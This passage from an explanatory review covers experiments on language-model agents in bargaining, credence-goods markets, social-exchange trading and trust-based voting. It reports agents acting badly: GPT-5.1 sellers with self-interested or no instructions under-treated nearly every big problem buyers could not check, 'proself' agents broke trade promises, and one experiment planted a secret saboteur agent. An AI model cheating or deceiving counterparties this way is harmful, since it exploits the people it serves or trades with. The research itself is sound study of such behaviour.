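Their actions were less extreme than these labels suggest. When selfless responders accepted an offer that they called unfavourable, they received $4.37 on average, not far from an equal share. This may be partly because the prompt did not specify who the offer had to be unfavourable to. The greedy proposers' 60% to 64% was also below the expected 70%, but the 70% refers to opening offers, so haggling may explain some of the gap. Even in their opening offers, though, greedy and selfless proposers were further from their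 expected ranges than fair ones.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative weakens the effect of extreme instructions. They did not compare the models with versions without this training, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, an agreement rate above 90% between "greedy" agents is weak evidence of how self-interested agents would behave if they fully pursued their objective.

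### Specifying how much to care about others

A designer might get better control by replacing a word like "greedy" with a number. Psychologists use a measure called *social value orientation*, which asks a person to choose between ways of dividing points with a stranger and converts the choices into an angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

A higher angle means more concern for the other person. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models real people's choices on this test, along with the resulting angle and its label. They prompted each model to act on these preferences, or to predict what a person with them would do.

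The label "cooperative" covers angles from about 22° to 57°, which includes both the welfare-maximising and fairness-maximising objectives. The following angles are calculated from what each kind of agent would choose on the test's six questions.

| Agent | Angle | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Between −8° and 8° | Individualist |
| Fairness-maximising | 37° | Cooperative |
| Welfare-maximising | 41° or 49° | Cooperative |

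The ranges arise because some agents are indifferent on one question. On another question, the options run from 50 points for oneself and 100 for the other person to 85 for oneself and 15 for the other. A welfare-maximising agent picks 50 and 100, which has the highest total, while a fairness-maximising agent picks 63 and 68. The individual choices therefore contain information about the agent's objective that is missing from the label.

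Saponara and colleagues tested the models in the *centipede game*, in which players take turns but don't negotiate. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or stop the game and take 75% of the pot, leaving 25% to the other player. If both players pass on all six turns, they get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

Two self-interested players who reason backwards from the end stop on the first turn, with 30 and 10 points. The combined score and the lower of the two scores both rise with every pass, reaching 240 and 60 if the second player stops on the sixth turn. Welfare-maximising and fairness-maximising players would therefore both pass at least until then, so the game can distinguish either type from a self-interested player but can't tell the two types apart.

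The prompts generally changed behaviour in the intended direction. Models with a higher angle, which gave more weight to the other player's outcome, were less likely to stop, except on the last turn of the version in which passing again leaves both players with nothing. On that turn they were slightly more likely to stop, which was better for both players. They were apparently responding to the consequences rather than treating "pass" as the polite choice.

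The size of the change was less reliable. The prompts brought the models' choices closer to those of the human players, cutting the average error by 25% in the version that ended with nothing and 36% in the version with an equal split. But many models kept much of their usual behaviour. Tossing a coin on every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did in the first version, and better than three did in the second. A negotiating agent needn't behave like a person, but a designer can't assume that the same stated degree of concern will affect every model equally.

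The models also had no stable degree of concern for others to begin with. Reversing the order of the options changed their scores on the test. Asking them to predict a participant's choice instead of making their own also changed the scores, and moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. The scores did not predict how the models played without special instructions, so a personality test is a poor way to find out what objective a model will follow. Saponara and colleagues ran all eight models with reasoning mode off, and models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

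### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent pursuing any of the three objectives must use what it knows about the other parties. A self-interested agent needs to know the least that its partner will accept, while a welfare-maximising or fairness-maximising agent needs to know how much each party would gain. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models could use such knowledge to make better offers. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, colour and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each case with the large Chinese model Qwen3-235B.

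On the scale below, 0 is the worst contract available to a party and 1 is its ideal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | **0.446** | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | **12%** |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | **0.729** | 0.419 | **1.148** | 14% |

Giving the seller information about the buyer raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. A self-interested seller should instead have used the information to find the contract that was best for itself among those the buyer would accept, as the proposer does in Benac and colleagues' game.

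The models interpreted the information well enough that, by the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities an informed buyer's reasoning attributed to the seller were correct. But agents often conceded without asking for anything in return. Sellers did so especially often. When the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The first price either side mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price.

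The problem persisted when the prompt required agents to name, before every offer, something to give up and something to ask for in return. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the agents' plans were inconsistent from one turn to the next.

When both sides had the information, the total was higher and the deals were closer to Pareto-optimal. *From Chats to Markets* reports a similar result. Its agents wrote down a private guess about the other side's limits before each message, and removing that step lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 3.5 points out of 100 in two-party tasks and 5.7 in larger markets. That score rewards efficient and even deals rather than one side's advantage. Knowing more about a partner therefore seems to help these models find deals that suit both sides, but not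 win more for themselves.

### A new objective or a change of tone

In these experiments, instructions changed more than the agents' wording but did not fully give them new objectives. A new objective would change which deals an agent offered and refused, and the change would persist when the other side pushed back. GPT-4's offers followed its instructions in the six-party talks, and most models in the centipede game became more cooperative when told to care more about the other player. But greedy bargainers settled for less than their instructions implied, and well-informed sellers gave away their advantage.

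Instructions to be selfish may be harder to follow because they conflict with the models' usual willingness to concede. In Anthropic's employee marketplace, asking for aggressive bargaining did not significantly affect prices. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that it did not significantly affect whether items sold either. But participants chose their agents' styles, and those who wanted a tough negotiator may have differed in other ways, so the result doesn't rule out an effect.

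Models already tend to cooperate, so it is harder to tell whether an instruction to cooperate had any effect. An agent that offers an even split when told to be fair might have done so without the instruction. A better test would use deals that the objectives rank differently, such as agreements A to D at the start of this comparison. The ultimatum and centipede games can't show whether a model told to "cooperate" is maximising the total payoff or the lowest individual payoff, and the six-party study had no separate instruction for each.

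Training can change these habits more thoroughly. Reward-trained language models, for example, learned to exploit their partners. A designer who has to rely on prompts could instead have a separate program calculate which offers best serve the objective and leave the conversation to the language model, a pairing that *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* suggests. The program would still need to know how much each party values the terms, and a model's guesses may not be good enough. In *From Chats to Markets*, simulating the opponent and comparing several possible offers before choosing one raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on a sample of 32 tasks only from 24.5 to 25.9.

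## Language-model agents that choose whom to deal with

When agents can choose their partners, a self-interested seller might get a high price from a buyer and never see that buyer again, while a seller that cares about its buyers might win repeat business or give away so much that it fails. In Benac and colleagues' game, an agent picks a partner by forecasting where each deal would lead, and the Diplomacy agents compared the best deal they could make with each player. Language models don't reliably make such calculations by themselves, and often choose based on something easier to see, such as a low price or a quick reply.

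### A market where sellers know more than buyers

People who take a car to a garage often can't tell what repair it needs or whether the mechanic did it. Economists call services like this *credence goods*. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for such goods using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Four sellers competed for four buyers.

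Each buyer has a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller can see which it is and chooses a treatment. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Every seller posts a price for each treatment. A buyer compares the posted prices and picks one seller, or stays out of the market and gets 1.6. A buyer that picks a seller must accept the treatment and pay what the seller charges.

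A seller can under-treat a big problem, over-treat a small one, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. It earns the most per customer by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. The buyer then has a 50% chance of getting 10, so its average payoff is 5 minus the higher price.

The total payoff depends on the treatments, not the prices. Honest treatment creates a gain of 8 from a small problem and 4 from a big one, which averages 6 per buyer, or 24 per round for the four buyers. If sellers always give the cheap treatment, the total averages 12 per round.

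The researchers told some sellers to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the combined payoff of themselves and the buyer. They told a third group to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, which the paper calls "inequity-averse", and gave a fourth group no objective. The fairness instruction didn't define fairness, and neither it nor the combined-payoff instruction covered sellers left without customers. All four sellers in a market had the same instruction.

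### Prices, cheating and who gained

In one-round markets, buyers avoided all but the welfare-maximising sellers. The fairness-maximising sellers posted average prices of 4 and 8. They were mostly honest, so a buyer could have expected a payoff of about 4 from them. But a buyer that feared being cheated would have expected 5 − 8 = −3, and no buyers chose them. Nearly every buyer chose the welfare-maximising sellers, which posted prices of 2 and 6, although cheating at those prices would also have caused buyers an average loss.

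Other markets lasted 16 rounds with the same eight agents. Self-interested sellers attracted almost no buyers at first, then cut their prices until most buyers took part. These are the averages per round when buyers could neither check the treatment nor recognise a seller from an earlier round.

| Sellers' instruction | Price paid | Big problems under-treated | Each seller's payoff | Each buyer's payoff | Total |
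|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3.95 | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 15.2 |
| No objective | 4.66 | 99.8% | **2.04** | 1.61 | 14.6 |
| Fairness | 4.37 | 1.7% | −0.01 | 5.55 | **22.2** |
| Total payoff | 3.43 | 6.4% | −0.82 | **6.23** | 21.7 |

The instruction strongly affected honesty. Without an objective, GPT-5.1 under-treated almost as consistently as when the researchers told it to be selfish. So although other models conceded readily in open bargaining, that doesn't guarantee honesty when the other side can't see what it is getting.

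The table probably understates how much the honest sellers added. If half the problems are big and sellers leave all of them unsolved, the total can't average more than 12, yet the self-interested sellers' markets averaged 15.2. More than half the problems in those runs must therefore have been small. With an even mix, the same prices and participation would have produced a total of about 10.

Sellers told to care about fairness treated buyers honestly, but payoffs were not equal. These sellers earned nothing on average, while their buyers got 5.55 each. An honest seller has to charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one to split the gain equally. The fairness sellers that won customers had posted average prices of only about 4 and 5. Competition probably explains the low prices, because a seller that insists on an equal split will have no customers if buyers prefer a cheaper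 rival. The worse-off side did better in the self-interested sellers' markets, where both sides averaged more than zero.

### How buyers chose, and what reputation changed

Buyers mostly went to the cheapest seller. Among self-interested sellers, those that won customers had posted an average price of 3.94 for the expensive treatment, compared with 6.29 for those that won none. A seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 in an earlier experiment with people in the same kind of market.

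In half of the 16-round markets, sellers kept the same label throughout, so buyers could recognise one that had treated them badly. Each buyer saw only its own history. Self-interested sellers still under-treated every big problem, and their buyers averaged 0.87 per round, below the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. Sellers with no objective became a little more honest, under-treating 87% of big problems instead of 99.8%.

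Erlei and Meub report that reputation lowered the total for self-interested sellers from 15.2 to 9.8 and raised it for sellers with no objective from 14.6 to 20.2. Neither change is good evidence about reputation, because the mix of big and small problems seems to have differed between the runs. Reputation had only a small effect on cheating, but that result is more reliable.

Buyers rarely punished cheating by leaving a seller who had failed to solve their problem, and they rarely used the prices to infer which treatment would earn the seller more. Self-interested sellers therefore had no reason to become honest. Newer models may be better at this kind of reasoning.

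### Whether caring sellers could survive competition

Welfare-maximising sellers lost money in these markets, so a business that used one would eventually have to change the agent's instructions or close. But the losses depended on the rules, which in some markets let buyers verify which treatment they had received and required sellers to charge the posted price for it. The next table shows each seller's average payoff per round.

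| Sellers' instruction | Treatment hidden, sellers anonymous | Treatment hidden, sellers recognisable | Treatment visible, sellers anonymous | Treatment visible, sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| No objective | **2.04** | **2.17** | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | −0.01 | 0.93 | **0.85** | **1.15** |
| Total payoff | −0.82 | −1.06 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

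When buyers could see the treatment, fairness-maximising sellers earned more than self-interested ones. Self-interested sellers still under-treated almost every big problem but could no longer charge the higher price when they did. Welfare-maximising sellers also made a small profit.

These payoffs come from separate markets, so they don't show which sellers would win customers if they competed directly. When treatments were hidden, the self-interested sellers that won customers had posted average prices of 1.12 and 3.94, while the welfare-maximising sellers that won customers had posted 2.86 and 5.16. Buyers that chose by price would have gone to the self-interested sellers.

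An honest seller can't easily match those prices, because its costs are 2 and 6 and its two prices must add up to at least 8 for it to break even. A seller that always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price breaks even as long as that price is at least 2. Suppose an honest seller posts 3 and 5, and a cheating one posts 3 and 4. Customers average a payoff of 6 with the honest seller and 1 with the cheating one. A buyer that looks only at prices still chooses the cheating seller, which earns 2 per customer while the honest seller earns nothing.

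Sellers that care about buyers are more likely to succeed if buyers know their objective. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used the same kind of market, but with human buyers and only one round. Human sellers could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate both tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each seller decided under several sets of rules, half of which also let sellers choose the model's objective. About 20% of those who delegated chose fairness, and a small majority chose an objective that gave some weight to the buyer.

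When buyers could see the chosen objectives, sellers whose agents gave weight to buyers' interests outcompeted both sellers with self-interested agents and those who had not delegated. The market also did better than one with only human sellers. These gains disappeared when the objectives were hidden, so disclosure helped sellers whose agents considered buyers' interests to attract customers, at least when the customers were people.

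This result depends on buyers being able to trust the disclosure, which they could in the experiment because the researchers reported the actual instruction. In a real market, a self-interested seller could claim to be fair, and Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary to make such claims credible. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice. If they had, some self-interested sellers might have chosen a caring agent to attract buyers, who would still have benefited if the agent followed its instructions.

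### Trading on promises that agents can break

Agents in a social-exchange simulation have a different reason to be trustworthy, because each needs goods that only the others produce. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025), three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded three resources for ten rounds. Each agent began with 5 units of every resource and received 15 more of its own speciality each round. A single unit was worth 1, a pair of different resources 4, and a set of all three 9.

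In each round, each agent could propose trades to one or both of the others. The agents then decided separately how much to hand over, and nothing forced them to keep their promises. After seeing what everyone had delivered, they rated each other from 1 to 5 and carried those ratings into the next round.

The researchers made some agents "proself", aiming to maximise their own gain, and others "prosocial", aiming for mutual benefit. Prosocial agents usually delivered what they had promised, while proself agents more often delivered less. Prosocial agents finished with resources worth 343 on average, compared with 300 for proself agents. The prosocial agents' results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 84 against 109. An agent that never traded would have finished with 195, and perfect sharing would have given each agent 495.

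The difference of 43 is suggestive but uncertain. The researchers ran each version five times, which gives 15 results for each type of agent if each agent's final holdings count as one result. Even if those 15 results were independent, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors. The smaller spread doesn't show that the worst-off agent did better, because it mixes differences between runs with differences within a group.

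The three agents in each group appear to have been either all proself or all prosocial. If so, the experiment shows how each kind of agent fares among its own kind, but not whether proself partners would exploit a prosocial agent or whether it would learn to avoid them. All agents, including the prosocial ones, had the basic goal of increasing the value of their own resources, so "prosocial" here does not mean welfare-maximising.

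Agents traded less with partners that broke promises. Later exchanges fell by 33% after a small shortfall, 65% after a moderate one and 97% after a large one. But the agents' prompts included instructions to reduce trade with unreliable partners and to stop dealing with those that repeatedly failed to deliver. The buyers in Erlei and Meub's market seem to have had no such instructions, and they did little to punish cheating. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the instructions may not be the only reason for the difference.

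When Wang and colleagues continued a simulation for ten more rounds after serious breaches of trust, the agents gradually resumed trading. Each agent had only two possible partners and needed both to complete a set of three resources. An agent can avoid a dishonest partner without losing out only if it can get what it needs elsewhere.

### Knowing whom to trust but failing to agree

Even when agents correctly identify an unreliable party, they may not use that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate 20 different projects in a row. Each project involved five issues with four options each, for 1,024 possible deals. The parties took turns proposing deals, and the first deal to get four of the five votes passed. If none passed within 15 rounds, each party got its no-deal payoff.

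One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four wanted a deal, although some were "hard bargainers" that held out for more than their minimum. Every project had at least seven deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties, and their votes were enough to pass any of them.

After each project, the honest agents rated their trust in every other party from 0 to 1, and they carried only these scores into the next negotiation. When there were two hard bargainers, the agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth project.

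The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in agreement for two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents with real scores chose their own criteria for trust. Those with advice were also told how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

| What the agents had | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
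| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | **47.0%** | 36.5% |
| Scores without advice | 46.5% | 45.0% | **47.0%** | 48.5% |
| Random scores with advice | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Real scores with advice | **53.5%** | **68.5%** | **47.0%** | **52.5%** |

Trust scores without advice didn't significantly raise agreement for either model, whichever of the three scoring methods agents used. To find out whether better scores or better use of them explained Grok's improvement, the researchers gave agents with advice the scores that agents had formed without it. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. Using scores formed with advice instead did not raise agreement significantly further.

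Many negotiations failed because a hard bargainer, holding out for a better deal, rejected one that met every honest party's minimum. The hard bargainer was itself an honest party, but its vote and the saboteur's were together enough to block the deal. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed negotiations among Gemini agents with trust scores and up to 48% of those among Grok agents. The hard bargainer usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote decisive.

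The agents couldn't exclude anyone from the talks, but they could choose whose votes to seek. When the agents had no trust scores, at most 13% of the proposals that the researchers classified were meant to pass without the least trusted party's vote. The share was 19% to 37% with scores alone and 41% to 52% with advice. Trust therefore affected whose votes the agents sought, even when it didn't produce more agreements.

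This experiment varied information rather than objectives. The honest parties all pursued their own priorities, and none was told to maximise the total payoff or the worst-off party's payoff. The choice of model mattered more than the trust scores. Without scores, the small DeepSeek-V4-Flash model reached agreement in 94.5% of negotiations with two hard bargainers, and almost never accepted a deal below a party's minimum.

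### Speed, personality and model ability

Agents with the same objective can choose very different partners because they search differently. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers' agents that looked for restaurants and building contractors. The researchers told each agent to find the cheapest business that met all of its customer's requirements, but agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. This gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer.

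The customers' combined payoff also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. When agents contacted more businesses that were a poor fit, a bad proposal was more likely to arrive first. A seller that cares about its customers but has a slow agent could therefore lose them to a faster rival with a worse offer.

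The way an agent describes itself can also affect whether others choose to deal with it. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), language models choosing among partners with the same stated ability preferred those described as open when the task was creative and those described as conscientious when it involved planning. An agent could therefore attract more partners by changing its description, without changing what it did for them.

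Anthropic's marketplace for its employees provides some evidence from real trades. Agents had to find their own trading partners in a market with more than 500 listed items. In the two runs that mixed models, Anthropic randomly assigned participants the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus. Across all the runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

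Part of this advantage may have come from finding better partners. In one run, the stronger model offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, attracted several interested buyers, and sold it for $65. In another, the weaker model offered the same ruby for $40 and sold it for $35. Anthropic warns that its price estimates could overstate the stronger model's bargaining advantage if it was also better at finding opportunities. The trial didn't compare selfish, fair and welfare-maximising instructions, so it provides evidence about ability rather than objectives.

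A market designer can also use a centralised matching system instead of letting agents choose their own partners. Each agent ranks its possible partners, and a fixed procedure pairs them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several such procedures with free negotiation among language-model agents. The procedures generally produced more efficient matches, and more stable ones, meaning that fewer agents would have preferred to leave their partners for each other. They also removed the advantage of replying first. But a matching procedure uses only the agents' rankings, so buyers that rank sellers by price alone could still be paired with a dishonest one.
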